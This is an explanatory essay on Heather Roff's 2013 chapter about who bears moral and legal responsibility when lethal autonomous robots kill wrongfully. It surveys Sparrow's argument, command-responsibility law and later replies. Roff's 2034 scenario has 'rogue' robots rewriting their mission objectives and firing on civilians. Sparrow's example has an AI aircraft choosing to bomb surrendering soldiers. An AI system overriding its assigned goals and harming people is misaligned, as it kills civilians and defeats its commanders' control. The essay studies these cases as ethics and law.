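# Heather Roff's "Killing in War" (2013): Who Is Responsible When Autonomous Robots Kill

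## Sparrow's argument that no one can answer for a robot's war crime

"Killing in War: Responsibility, Liability and Lethal Autonomous Robots", by Heather M. Roff, is about whether any person can fairly be held responsible when weapons that pick their own targets kill wrongfully. It is chapter 26 of Allhoff, Evans and Henschke's *Routledge Handbook of Ethics and War* (2013), a collection on just war theory, the ethics of when and how people may fight wars. Roff is a political theorist who, according to Roff's CV, earned a doctorate at the University of Colorado in 2010 and was teaching at the University of Denver when the book came out. Roff told the Carnegie Council in *AI, Military Ethics, & Being Alchemists of Meaning* (2024) that the interest in robots grew out of a dissertation on humanitarian intervention. Sending machines seemed to meet the objection that a state should not risk its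 soldiers for strangers, until Roff saw that doing so would also imply that those strangers were not worth human lives.

This account of the chapter is based on Roff's 2011 abstract for a related paper, *Command Responsibility and Lethal Autonomous Robots*, and on other authors' descriptions of the chapter, not on the chapter's text. One of those authors, Schieman, groups Roff with writers whose arguments resemble one that the philosopher Robert Sparrow published in 2007.

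### Weapons, responsibility and two kinds of liability

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Around 2013 Roff and the United Nations called these weapons "lethal autonomous robots", or LARs. Such weapons have already killed people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. In July 2026 Russian drones flying without their operators' control killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

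*Jus in bello* is the set of moral and legal rules on how to fight a war, as distinct from whether to fight it. The best known is discrimination, which requires combatants to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, mostly soldiers from civilians.

"Responsible" has several meanings that are easy to confuse. A landslide is causally responsible for the deaths it causes, but nobody blames it. People are morally responsible for something when it is appropriate to blame or praise them for it. Legal responsibility concerns what a court may do to a person, and someone can be legally responsible without being to blame, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's carelessness. Everyone agrees that a robot can cause a death, but Sparrow's argument is about moral and legal responsibility.

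"Liability", the other word in Roff's title, is even more ambiguous. In law, to be liable for a harm is to owe compensation or face punishment for it. This liability is sometimes strict, meaning it does not depend on intent, knowledge or negligence. Just war theorists also speak of liability to attack, which means having forfeited the right not to be attacked. Jeff McMahan gave the best-known account of this in a 2009 book. His *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War* (2011) restates the criterion for liability to attack as moral responsibility for a threat of wrongful harm.

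One of the two senses can apply to a person without the other. On McMahan's view, a soldier who fights by the rules for an unjust cause may well be liable to attack, even with a good excuse for having joined up, because liability to attack does not require culpability. Yet McMahan also holds that nobody should punish that soldier for killing enemy combatants, since the law permits it. A captured war criminal, by contrast, deserves a trial but on McMahan's account is not liable to attack, because killing the prisoner would avert no threat.

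Roff's 2013 chapter has the same main title as McMahan's book *Killing in War*, and Roff wrote a chapter about McMahan for a 2017 collection, but neither fact shows that the 2013 chapter builds on McMahan's theory.

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine does harm and no one is responsible for it, though a human who did the same would have been. Andreas Matthias coined the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which was about learning machines in general, not only weapons. Traditionally, a machine's maker or operator is responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that if a machine goes on learning after it leaves the factory, its maker and operator are in principle unable to predict its behaviour, and so cannot be morally responsible or liable for it. He thought society must either give up such machines or live with the gap, and that giving them up was unrealistic.

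Sparrow neither cites Matthias nor uses the phrase "responsibility gap", though later writers routinely apply it to his argument. Unlike Matthias, he concludes that we should do without such machines when they are weapons.

### The surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and clearly signalled that they want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the machine had reasons for the bombing, and that there was no targeting error or confusion in its orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that the bombing would frighten other enemy troops. Sparrow adds in a note that these reasons need not be thoughts in any rich sense. The machine could simply make a weighted calculation over battlefield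 factors, and an observer could describe the result in terms of "reasons".

A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues that when a robot does it, there is nobody to charge. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A war can be just only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes. Using a weapon that typically makes this impossible is wrong.
2. When an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, the candidates are the people who designed or programmed it, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine.
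3. Unless they were negligent, the designers and programmers are not responsible, because they could neither predict nor control the machine's choice.
4. The commanding officer is not responsible, because the orders did not determine the machine's choice.
5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. So no one can justly bear responsibility for the killing, and it is unethical to use such weapons in war.

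Simpson and Müller, who reject Sparrow's argument, call it the "responsibility trilemma". The argument works only if its list of candidates for responsibility is complete, and Sparrow does not argue separately that it is.

Sparrow's argument also depends heavily on the meaning of "autonomous". Sparrow applies the word to cruise missiles and torpedoes that already existed in 2007, but says these fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons. The argument is about machines with a stronger kind of autonomy, which form and revise their own "beliefs" and "values", learn from experience, and act on the result in ways that are neither random nor fully predictable. Sparrow takes no position on whether any machine will really be like this, and claims only that the more truly a machine makes its own choices, the less anyone else can answer for them.

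That conditional rests on the principle that nobody else is responsible for an autonomous agent's actions, because they originate in the agent and reflect its own ends. Sparrow concedes in a note that this is an oversimplification, since other people can share responsibility by creating the circumstances in which the agent acts, or by helping. The concession is larger than its placement suggests, because an officer who arms a machine and sends it towards enemy troops has surely helped to create those circumstances.

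### Why someone has to answer

Sparrow gives two reasons for his opening premise, and a reader could accept one and reject the other.

One reason Sparrow gives for requiring that someone be responsible is respect for the enemy. He argues that if morality governs war at all, the least we owe the people we kill is that someone accepts responsibility for the decision to kill them, and that doing less treats them like vermin. Their relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed. Sparrow reconsidered the argument from respect in a later paper, *Robots and respect*, and found it weaker than critics of autonomous weapons tend to suppose, but still strong enough to support a ban.

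Sparrow's other reason is that the laws of war stop working if no one can be held responsible for breaking them. A rule that combatants must spare civilians has to be addressed to someone, and applying it means finding whoever broke it. If nobody can identify who is responsible for war crimes, no one can be prosecuted, and Sparrow expects this to have a disastrous effect on how armies fight. Unlike the argument from respect, this argument appeals to consequences, so it depends on facts about deterrence.

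Sparrow accepts that war produces some accidental deaths for which no one is to blame, and counts these as regrettable failures to meet the requirement. Sparrow objects to weapons whose nature makes such deaths typical, and thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines, because when one goes off, nobody has taken responsibility for deciding who dies.

The requirement that someone answer for killing in war covers every death, including lawful ones. If a robot really chooses its targets, then on Sparrow's reasoning no human answers for its lawful kills either, though people notice this only when it commits a war crime. The allowance for accidents therefore doesn't solve the problem, even if the robot bombs prisoners only once in ten thousand missions.

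### Programmer, commander, machine

Sparrow blames programmers for a robot's war crime if their negligence caused it. But the makers may have told the buyers that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case responsibility passes to whoever deploys it anyway. More importantly, a system that learns from its surroundings may come to act on what it has learned as much as on its original program. Sparrow compares holding its programmers responsible to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

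That points towards the commanding officer, whom the armed forces that wanted these weapons preferred to hold responsible. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that some shells may land off target, accepts that risk in giving the order, and is responsible for the people they kill. By that precedent, an officer who sends a robot into battle would seem to be responsible for the people it kills.

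Sparrow replies that the comparison treats a "smart" weapon as a dumb one. If autonomy were only unpredictability, we would be less confident that a more autonomous weapon would hit what we intend, yet its supporters expect it to be more accurate than a shell. Sparrow concludes that autonomy must be the capacity to choose. Orders influence a machine that chooses, but they do not determine what it does, and past some point it becomes unfair to punish an officer for decisions the officer did not control.

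This is the weakest step in the argument. Sparrow admits that the sense in which the machine "could" have done otherwise remains "somewhat mysterious". It is also not obvious why an officer who knowingly takes a risk escapes responsibility because the outcome depends on a machine's choice rather than on something like the wind. Most of the later replies challenge this step.

The step also limits which real weapons the argument applies to. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, reports that the drones in the Zaporizhzhia strike were trained to target fuel canisters, and there were some near a petrol station. One drone misjudged its flight path and exploded close to three people who were running for shelter. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets is likely a war crime. If so, the wrong lies largely in a decision that people made beforehand, and the stray drone looks much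 more like a stray shell than like Sparrow's bomber. Someone could then be charged even though the weapon was autonomous by the ordinary definition.

The last candidate for responsibility is the robot itself, which Sparrow does not dismiss out of hand. His argument rests on the idea that anyone morally responsible for an act is a proper object of blame, and so of punishment. We could restrain or destroy a robot, or dock any wages it earned. But Sparrow thinks that, on the most plausible theories of punishment, none of this counts unless the robot suffers in a way that moves us. A grieving relative who asks whether the robot has been punished will not be satisfied to hear that its gears lack oil. Sparrow proposes a demanding test. If we punished the robot and then found out that another machine had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had done the robot a serious wrong.

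Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever pass, but his argument requires only that none will in the foreseeable future. A machine that did pass would also defeat its own purpose. Armies want robots so that fewer soldiers die, but losing such a robot would matter as much as losing a soldier.

### Child soldiers

This result seems odd, because the machine is autonomous enough to relieve its commander of responsibility but not autonomous enough to bear any itself. Sparrow replies that armies have already used agents like this, namely child soldiers.

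A child soldier makes decisions, and whoever gives the orders does not fully control them. But children do not grasp the full moral meaning of what they do, so punishing them is not appropriate. This would be true even of a reliable child soldier; a child assassin might be a surer way to kill one particular person than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow infers that there is a region, fuzzy at both edges, between things that merely pass on someone else's agency and full moral agents. He thinks machines will reach this region easily but that it will be very hard for them to become full moral agents.

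Sparrow argues that a robot could be too autonomous for its commander to be responsible for its actions, yet not autonomous enough to be responsible itself. In practice we tend to pretend such cases don't exist and assign responsibility to one side or the other. For robots, that would mean holding the commander responsible regardless. Sparrow accepts that this is possible, so his final conclusion is milder than the claim that no one is responsible. He concludes that deploying these weapons is unfair either to the people they kill, if nobody answers for the deaths, or to the officer, if the officer answers for something no one could control.

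### Keeping a human in charge of the trigger

The obvious remedy is to require a person to approve each strike. When Sparrow wrote in 2002 to the manager of the US Army's Future Combat Systems project, which aimed to field a "robot army" by 2012, the manager quickly insisted that this would be the rule. Sparrow grants that the rule would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but he doesn't expect it to last. Combat keeps getting faster, and some of it, especially air combat, will leave too little time for a human to decide. An enemy can also jam or attack the radio link between operator and weapon. Once one country fields weapons that work without the link, its rivals have a strong incentive to follow. The strikes near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia support at least his forecast that armies would start to do without human approval.

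A similar problem can arise even when a human makes the final decision. Sparrow describes research on cockpit systems in which an artificial intelligence interprets radar and other sensor data and shows the pilot moving icons, each marked as friend or foe, with a threat level and a likely path. The pilot has moments to act and no independent way of checking the icons. If one is wrong and the pilot fires on it, the pilot has decided to kill based on a classification that no human made. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible, and leaves the question open. He has the same worry about missile defence, where a person may decide whether to launch a counter-strike while a machine works out which of several hundred incoming objects are real warheads.

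## Roff's argument about commanders, makers and machines

In the 2011 abstract, Roff argues that command responsibility, the doctrine in international law that makes officers answerable for crimes they neither committed nor ordered, cannot apply to robots. Her objection to charging the commanding officer for a robot's war crime is legal, while Sparrow thinks the charge would be unfair to the officer.

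### Command responsibility

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* (2021), distinguishes two ways a commander can be guilty of a war crime. A commander who orders the crime is directly responsible. Under what is called command responsibility, a commander who orders nothing unlawful may still be indirectly responsible for a subordinate's crime if they did nothing to prevent or punish it.

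Courts outlined the doctrine in the trials after the Second World War. It entered treaty law in 1977 through Article 86 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 87 sets out the underlying duties, requiring commanders to make sure that their subordinates know the rules, step in when they learn that a breach is coming, and discipline or prosecute offenders where appropriate. Article 28 of the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court contains another version of the doctrine. To convict a military commander under it, a prosecutor has to show broadly five things.

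1. The accused was a commander, or in effect acted as one, and the offenders were forces under that command.
2. Those forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
3. The commander knew that they were committing it or about to commit it, or should have known in the circumstances.
4. The commander had effective control over them, which international tribunals take to mean the material ability to prevent and punish their crimes.
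5. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly, and the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to hand the matter to the authorities.

The treaties word the knowledge requirement differently. Under Article 86, it is enough that superiors had information that should have led them to conclude that a breach was under way or coming. Under the Rome Statute, it is enough that they "should have known". The ICRC treats these as essentially the same idea, constructive knowledge. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, think they differ. They cite the Blaškić case, in which the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal ruled that negligence was not enough. The commander must have had information available that gave notice of crimes, and awareness of some low risk did not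 count. They read the Rome Statute as deliberately broader. The difference matters a good deal for robots, because a commander may be aware only of a risk.

### The robots of 2034

Roff's abstract belongs to a related earlier paper, not to the 2013 chapter. It opens with a scenario set in 2034, when the United States has fully autonomous robots for air, land and sea and deploys them in place of human soldiers. In the first large-scale assault, several "rogue" robots rewrite their mission objectives and fire on civilians and the few remaining friendly ground troops. Afterwards, international observers call for war crimes tribunals.

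According to Roff, present-day roboticists would hold the commanding officer responsible, because someone gave the robot permission to act on their behalf. Roff replies that permission is not enough, since the doctrine of command responsibility also depends on what the commander knew and could control. The paper sets out to trace the doctrine from the early twentieth century onwards and then explain the basic programming of "learning automata". Roff argues that this programming makes the robots impossible to control, so the commander lacks both knowledge and control. Roff concludes that nobody can hold the commander responsible, and that legal responsibility for violations of *jus in bello* "will disappear from the battlefield".

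The abstract names only knowledge and control, but the other elements of the doctrine cause trouble too.

Command responsibility covers crimes by subordinates, so it applies only if the robots are more like soldiers than like missiles. It is not clear that they are. A court would treat someone who deliberately fired a missile at civilians as the perpetrator, not as the missile's commander. Wood reports in *The Problem with Killer Robots* that Roff describes autonomous weapons on the first page of the chapter (p. 352) "as not simply weapons but a class of combatants". Wood objects that this confuses the rules for how combatants behave with the rules for developing and using weapons. If Wood is right, command responsibility is the wrong doctrine to test. But treating the robots as weapons would not make the 2034 commander guilty either. Article 30 of the Rome Statute normally requires that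 the accused meant to cause the result or was aware that it would occur in the ordinary course of events, and the commander in Roff's story did not expect a massacre.

The next difficulty is whether the robots commit a crime at all. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report calling for a ban on these weapons, argues that a robot cannot have the mental state that a crime requires. Command responsibility would then never apply, because there would be no crime by a subordinate for a superior to have failed to prevent. This objection is broader than Roff's, because it would hold even for a robot that learned nothing and behaved entirely predictably. It is also more of a technicality, which states could remove by amending the treaty. Judges have less freedom to do so, because Article 22 requires them to interpret crimes strictly and forbids extending them by analogy. *Algorithms, Automation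 and Accountability* (2025), a post on the blog Justice in Conflict, argues that command responsibility and the other traditional forms of criminal responsibility must now evolve, because they assume human agents capable of intent, knowledge and control.

Roff's case is stronger because the robots change their objectives instead of merely misidentifying their targets. A human soldier who honestly mistook civilians for fighters might not be guilty of a war crime, because under Article 32 a mistake of fact excludes responsibility if it negates the required mental element. If so, a robot that made the same mistake would create no gap in criminal responsibility. But a soldier who decided to start shooting civilians would plainly be guilty.

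Before the assault, the commander presumably knew that the robots learned and so might do something unexpected. Malik and colleagues, who write about autonomous cyber weapons, argue that knowing what a system could do is the kind of knowledge the Blaškić judges found inadequate. They add that a system acting at machine speed may give no warning before the harm occurs. A prosecutor would have a better chance under the Rome Statute, particularly if the robots had done something similar in tests. But Roff's example is the first large-scale assault, so there is no combat record to learn from. A commander who ordered a second assault would know about the first massacre and would find it much harder to plead ignorance.

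In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman gives a human example of ignored warnings. Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq, took part in the rape and murder of a girl and killed her family. Green had told a psychiatrist, the brigade chaplain and the battalion commander that he wanted to kill, and had written on a screening form that killing Iraqis was his only interest. Schieman argues that Green's superiors share the moral blame because they kept him on duty despite overwhelming evidence that he could not kill discriminately. Schieman thinks shared responsibility and command responsibility are also enough to determine who is to blame for what robots do. This seems right for a robot with a bad record, but it does not settle who is to blame when the robot's record is clean.

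The abstract moves too quickly over the question of control. The robots in its story are also shooting at friendly troops, who would presumably report it. The commander would then know what is happening, and responsibility would depend on whether anyone could stop it. Human Rights Watch notes that a commander might be unable to because communications have broken down, the robot acts too fast, or only specialists can reprogram it. But if a working recall signal exists and the commander does not send it, the fact that the robots learn is no excuse, because an unpredictable machine can still be switched off. Roff's argument therefore requires robots that nobody can stop, and the ability to learn does not by itself make them unstoppable.

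Roff's argument is stronger when it considers timing, because there may be no moment at which the commander both knows about a crime and can prevent it. Before the launch, the commander can prevent any crime by not deploying the robots, but has no particular reason to expect one. Once the shooting starts, the commander knows about the crime but may no longer be able to stop it. Malik and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which so much time passes between the decision to authorise an attack and its execution that the commander can disclaim knowledge of what the system did.

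The last element, failure to act, depends on the others. The law requires only measures within the commander's power, so a commander who could not stop the robots has not failed to act. Punishing the robots afterwards would make no sense, as Human Rights Watch observes. The commander could still report the massacre for investigation, but there would be no subordinate to put on trial. The Article 87 duty to make sure that subordinates know the rules fits robots just as badly, since a robot's equivalent of knowing the rules comes largely from the people who built and tested it.

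### Makers, states and strict liability

Even if Roff is right about commanders, other people might bear legal responsibility. Roff does not discuss the robots' makers in the abstract. Human Rights Watch argues that in most cases it would be unreasonable to punish a programmer or manufacturer, who might not have intended or even foreseen what the robot did. Suing them for damages would also be hard. In the United States, manufacturers are immune if they built the weapon to the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead the military. They are also immune from civil claims over acts committed in wartime. A victim who got past these immunities would still have to prove that the weapon was defective, and a robot that kills civilians may have worked as designed.

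State responsibility is harder to rule out. Malik and colleagues point out that international law treats the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, as the conduct of the state. The state's responsibility is therefore the same whether a soldier or a machine carried out the attack. The Rome Statute expressly leaves this responsibility in place. At most, then, individuals' criminal responsibility disappears in 2034. That would still be a serious loss, because a state cannot be imprisoned, although it can pay compensation.

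A government could try to keep commanders responsible by making them strictly liable for what robots do. Roff rejects this because it would "vitiate the entire doctrine of command responsibility".

The abstract gives no reason, but the structure of the doctrine suggests one. Commanders are guilty because they failed in a duty, and the duty covers only what they could have done. The ICRC therefore insists that command responsibility is not strict liability. If a court convicted commanders no matter how carefully they had supervised, it would no longer be punishing a failure to supervise. It would also weaken the incentive to supervise, since good supervision would be no defence.

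This is a convincing objection to changing Article 28 for everyone. It is less convincing against a separate rule that covered only robots and left the existing law in place for human troops. Roff would need a reason to think the lower standard would spread, and the abstract does not contain one. The objection also does not apply to civil schemes that compensate victims without proof of fault. Human Rights Watch opposes relying on these schemes because compensation does not punish anyone or do enough to deter future crimes.

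### What other authors report of the chapter

*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich 2019), which argues that commanders have enough control to be responsible, contains the most detailed reports of the 2013 chapter. Himmelreich cites page 354 for the view that the machine is not responsible because it fails some necessary condition for moral responsibility, but does not specify which condition Roff has in mind. Wood refers readers to pages 353–354 for the difference between "autonomy" and "autonomous" in debates about robots. Roff might naturally argue there that robots are autonomous without having the autonomy that responsibility requires, but neither Himmelreich nor Wood reports this.

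Reports of what the chapter says about commanders conflict. Himmelreich cites page 357 for the claims that the commander lacks control and foresight. These claims closely match the two missing requirements in the 2011 abstract, which is the best evidence that the chapter continues the earlier argument. But Himmelreich also cites page 358 for the suggestion that the commander does have control. The same paper lists the chapter both among works that say responsibility gaps will arise and among those that say the commander may be responsible.

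Himmelreich explains part of this in a note, describing the chapter as concerned with legal, not moral, responsibility, and as considering the commander as only one option among several, including developers. But Himmelreich adds that Roff does not aim to argue for or against the commander's responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with the statement elsewhere in Himmelreich's paper that Roff, like Sparrow, rules out each candidate in turn, because ruling out the commander means arguing against the commander's responsibility.

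Other writers see no ambiguity. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, count Roff, Sparrow and Matthias as "pessimists", who think the responsibility gap is inevitable and cannot be solved. Wood, like Schieman, groups Roff with Sparrow, but says they claim only that it will be difficult or impossible to determine who is accountable. None of these authors cites a page for their reading.

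The pessimistic reading is probably better, because it fits both the abstract and Himmelreich's account of page 357. The reference to page 358 would make sense if the chapter argued against the commander's responsibility and then discussed the opposite view. But the chapter runs to page 364, and none of these references goes beyond page 358, so they do not show what Roff finally concludes.

Some authors date the chapter to 2014, but Wood's "Roff 2014" is a different work, which he describes as raising narrower objections to these weapons.

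### Roff and Sparrow compared

The table sets Sparrow's argument beside Roff's abstract and the reports of the chapter.

| | Sparrow (2007) | Roff's 2011 abstract | Roff's 2013 chapter, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Rules out makers, commander and machine in turn | Tests the commander against one legal doctrine | Rules out candidates in turn (Himmelreich) |
| Kind of responsibility | Moral and legal | Legal | Mainly legal (Himmelreich) |
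| Why not the commander | Punishing an officer for choices the officer did not control is unfair | The doctrine requires knowledge and control, and both are absent | No control or foresight on p. 357, but control suggested on p. 358 (Himmelreich) |
| Conclusion | Using such weapons in war is unethical | Legal responsibility disappears from the battlefield | The gap resists solution (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke) |

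The abstract does not say that using the robots is wrong. Himmelreich attributes that further conclusion to several authors, including Roff, but any account of how she reaches it would be guesswork.

Sparrow and Roff both object to holding the commander responsible regardless of fault, but for different reasons. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to the officer. Roff objects that the law would no longer distinguish commanders who neglect their duty from those who do not. Someone who thinks officers accept such risks when they take command could dismiss Sparrow's objection and still share Roff's concern.

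A legal argument is easier to check than a moral one because the requirements are written down and courts have applied them. It also becomes outdated more easily, because the law can change. If states amended Article 28 or created a new offence of recklessly deploying a robot, the gap that Roff describes would shrink without any change in the robots. Sparrow's argument would still apply, because a new law could not make it fair to punish the officer.

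The law also differs from Sparrow on child soldiers, whom he compares to robots. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person can commit a crime through someone else, even if that other person is not criminally responsible. A general who deliberately used a child to murder prisoners could therefore be guilty as a perpetrator, however much the child decided alone. The article does not cover robots, because they are not persons, but states could extend it to them. Even then, it would apply only to commanders who intended the crime, and the commander in Roff's scenario did not.

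## Replies: control, accidents and accepting responsibility in advance

Most critics of Sparrow and Roff agree with them that nobody can sensibly blame the robot, but disagree with them about the people involved. Some think the commander has enough control to be responsible. Others think that a wrongful death without a culprit can be an accident, or that a person could volunteer to take the blame. Because Sparrow asks whom we can fairly blame and Roff asks whom a court could convict, a reply that works against Sparrow may still fail against Roff.

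### Controlling a risk

Sparrow and Roff both deny that the commander controls what the robot does. Himmelreich responds by defining control. Under this definition, called "robust tracking control", a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order the commander can give such that:

1. if the commander gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
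2. if the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Himmelreich deliberately defines control strictly. Merely making an outcome more likely does not count, so Sparrow and Roff can hardly object that his definition is too easy to meet.

A commander who orders a reliable robot to bomb a particular compound controls that bombing. Suppose instead that the commander orders the robot to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and it finds and bombs one while out of contact. The commander does not control this particular bombing, because in a similar situation the robot might have bombed a different target or none. But Himmelreich argues that the commander does control a broader outcome, namely that the robot goes out and bombs some target or none. On his view, the commander controls a risk, and we often hold people responsible for taking risks.

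Suppose tests show that on one patrol in a thousand, a robot carries out an attack that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. A commander orders 5,000 patrols. On average, five of them will include such an attack, and if the patrols are independent, the chance that none will is under 1 per cent. The commander cannot know which patrols will go wrong or who will die, and so does not control any particular death. But the outcome "at least one wrongful attack" very nearly fits Himmelreich's definition of control, because it almost always occurs if the commander orders the patrols and never occurs otherwise.

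The argument looks weaker for a single patrol. The commander controls only that the robot goes out and then either bombs something or doesn't, which is true of any deployment. Sparrow never denied that officers control whether to deploy robots, so the question is whether that much control is enough to make them responsible.

Himmelreich uses two cases to argue that people can be responsible for deaths they do not fully control. In one, a killer operates a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but is plainly responsible. In the other, a mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the risk, and both the climber and a ranger die. The first case gives his argument only limited support, because the machine is certain to kill an innocent person. The rescue is more like war, but it supports only the weaker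 conclusion that the commander is answerable, meaning that others can demand an explanation and perhaps an apology. Himmelreich leaves open when a commander is also to blame.

Answerability addresses one of Sparrow's reasons for requiring responsibility much better than the other. If respect for the dead requires someone to own the decision and explain it to the relatives, a commander who answers for the risk does much of this. But an apology is not enough if the purpose is to deter war crimes by punishing them.

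Himmelreich also has to give up the intuitive view that the commander is responsible for the bombing itself, not only for risking it. Other philosophers keep that view and deny that responsibility requires control. Some hold that luck can make us responsible for outcomes beyond our control. Others trace responsibility to an earlier decision that we did control, as with a drunk driver.

Responsibility would be harder to establish in court, because command responsibility requires knowledge and effective control. The commander of the 5,000 patrols knows the failure rate and could prevent every attack by cancelling the patrols. But Danaher (2017), discussing the legal scholar Neha Jain's work in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, notes that the superior's control must also coincide in time with the crime, so the timing problem in Roff's case arises here too.

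Danaher also considers whether commanders could be guilty through recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial risk. Lawyers disagree about whether the accused must foresee the specific harm or only harm of that general kind. If foreseeing the general kind is enough, the commander of the 5,000 patrols looks reckless. A negligence standard would cover more people, because a reasonable commander always foresees some risk in using a lethal weapon. Danaher warns that treating this risk alone as enough for guilt could discourage armies from using or developing autonomous weapons, though campaigners for a ban might welcome that.

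Roff gives no failure rates for the rogue robots in her 2034 assault. Himmelreich thinks that anyone can foresee that a robot may attack the wrong people, either by misidentifying them or by forming a bad intention. That is true, but it isn't enough to make whoever deploys the robot responsible for the attack. Any general who sends human troops into battle can foresee that some of them may commit crimes, and we do not convict every such general.

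Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter published by a US defence institute, places the commander's fault before the system is used. Commanders exercise control when they test a system, set its limits and authorise its use, rather than by stopping it in mid-flight. Filler argues that a commander who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate killing to it. On this view, any gap in accountability results from the institution's deliberate or negligent choice, not from the technology. Filler's model is the navy's practice of relieving a captain of command after a negligent collision, even if she was asleep when it happened.

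This is a good answer to Sparrow if the army did not understand its robots, because the army was then culpable for launching them. It is a weaker answer to Roff, because losing a command is not a criminal conviction and because somebody on the bridge was negligent in the captain's case. Filler also says that commanders have delegated only execution when a system stays within the limits they set, but Roff's robots do not stay within them.

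### Accidents and tolerance levels

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. The Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, abducted and armed children, and Simpson and Müller think its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for the killings those children committed. They say it is negligent to give dangerous equipment to someone who lacks the competence to use it, for example by letting a learner drive alone, and that the same is true of deploying nearly autonomous robots. This argument is convincing when unjust killings are likely, as they were in Kony's case, but less convincing for a robot with an excellent record, because deploying it may not be negligent.

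Simpson and Müller treat simpler robots, whose goals the programmers have fixed, differently. They think these robots can cause wrongful deaths for which nobody is to blame, and that this can be acceptable. They compare the robots with a bridge, which engineers must make reliable under specified conditions, such as loads of up to 5 tons. They call the required degree of reliability the bridge's "tolerance level". If the bridge collapses because the engineer used too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. If it collapses because someone drives a 7-ton truck over it, the driver is to blame. But if it collapses after rain so heavy that it falls only once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because building a stronger bridge would have been a waste of resources.

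For robots, the tolerance level would include how often they may attack the wrong people. Simpson and Müller give the example of one non-combatant for every hundred combatants. Regulators would set the level, engineers would build robots to meet it, and commanders would use them only in approved conditions. If everyone did this and a robot still killed a civilian, nobody would be to blame. Someone might still owe compensation, as a drug company might to a patient who suffers a rare side effect.

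But the civilians never agreed to this risk, and the army that sends the robots is protecting its own soldiers. Simpson and Müller reply that a war fought with robots should be compared with one fought by human soldiers. A dam puts the villagers below it in new danger because it may burst, but they are better off if it lowers their overall risk of drowning. Similarly, civilians are better off if robots are less dangerous to them than soldiers are.

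Reducing total deaths would not be enough to justify robots, because a policy can do that by putting a few people in greater danger. Simpson and Müller illustrate this with an imaginary population of 20 million.

| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Endanger a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
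| Help everyone unequally | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |
| Help everyone equally | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Endangering a minority is objectionable even though it causes fewer deaths than halving everyone's risk. Simpson and Müller think robots would instead help everyone, though unequally. Soldiers on the side with robots would escape the risk of combat, and enemy civilians would face less risk than before. Helping everyone equally would be fairer, but robots can't do that. Simpson and Müller therefore require robots to endanger civilians less than an all-human army would, and as little as is technologically feasible.

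Simpson and Müller do not claim to settle the empirical question of whether robots will meet the first condition, but they think some will, most obviously in the air, under water and in other places with few civilians. Their comparison also assumes that the same war would happen with or without robots. If robots make governments more willing to fight, civilians could face more risk overall even if each battle is safer. Simpson and Müller call this objection serious and leave it open.

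The philosopher Sebastian Köhler also treats some of these deaths as accidents, comparing robots with working animals such as police dogs. A handler who neglects precautions is responsible for the harm the dog does. Köhler thinks that if the handler met every duty of care, the harm is an accident and we should not speak of a responsibility gap.

But a robot that decides to bomb prisoners is not much like a storm. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, points out that people make robots and could choose not to, which is not true of hurricanes. Champagne also argues that talk of malfunction misses the point, because an autonomous machine can "unexpectedly function". A robot built to make its own choices is working as designed even when it makes a terrible one, whereas a bridge that collapses has failed to do what its builders wanted.

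These are real differences, but they do not clearly help Sparrow. If the killing is unlike a storm because somebody chose to release the robot, that person is an obvious candidate for responsibility. Choosing a target is also not enough to set robots apart from police dogs, which choose whom to bite. Champagne's main argument, directed at Peter Königs, is that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition. This argument is weaker, because Königs can reply that responsibility gaps, so defined, do not exist.

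Human armies also leave some wrongful deaths unpunished. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller therefore argues that accountability gaps created by autonomous weapons are a concern only if they are larger than existing ones. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, objects to treating any of these gaps as inevitable. It adds that many states use military AI in teams with humans, which makes it hard to compare the records of humans and machines.

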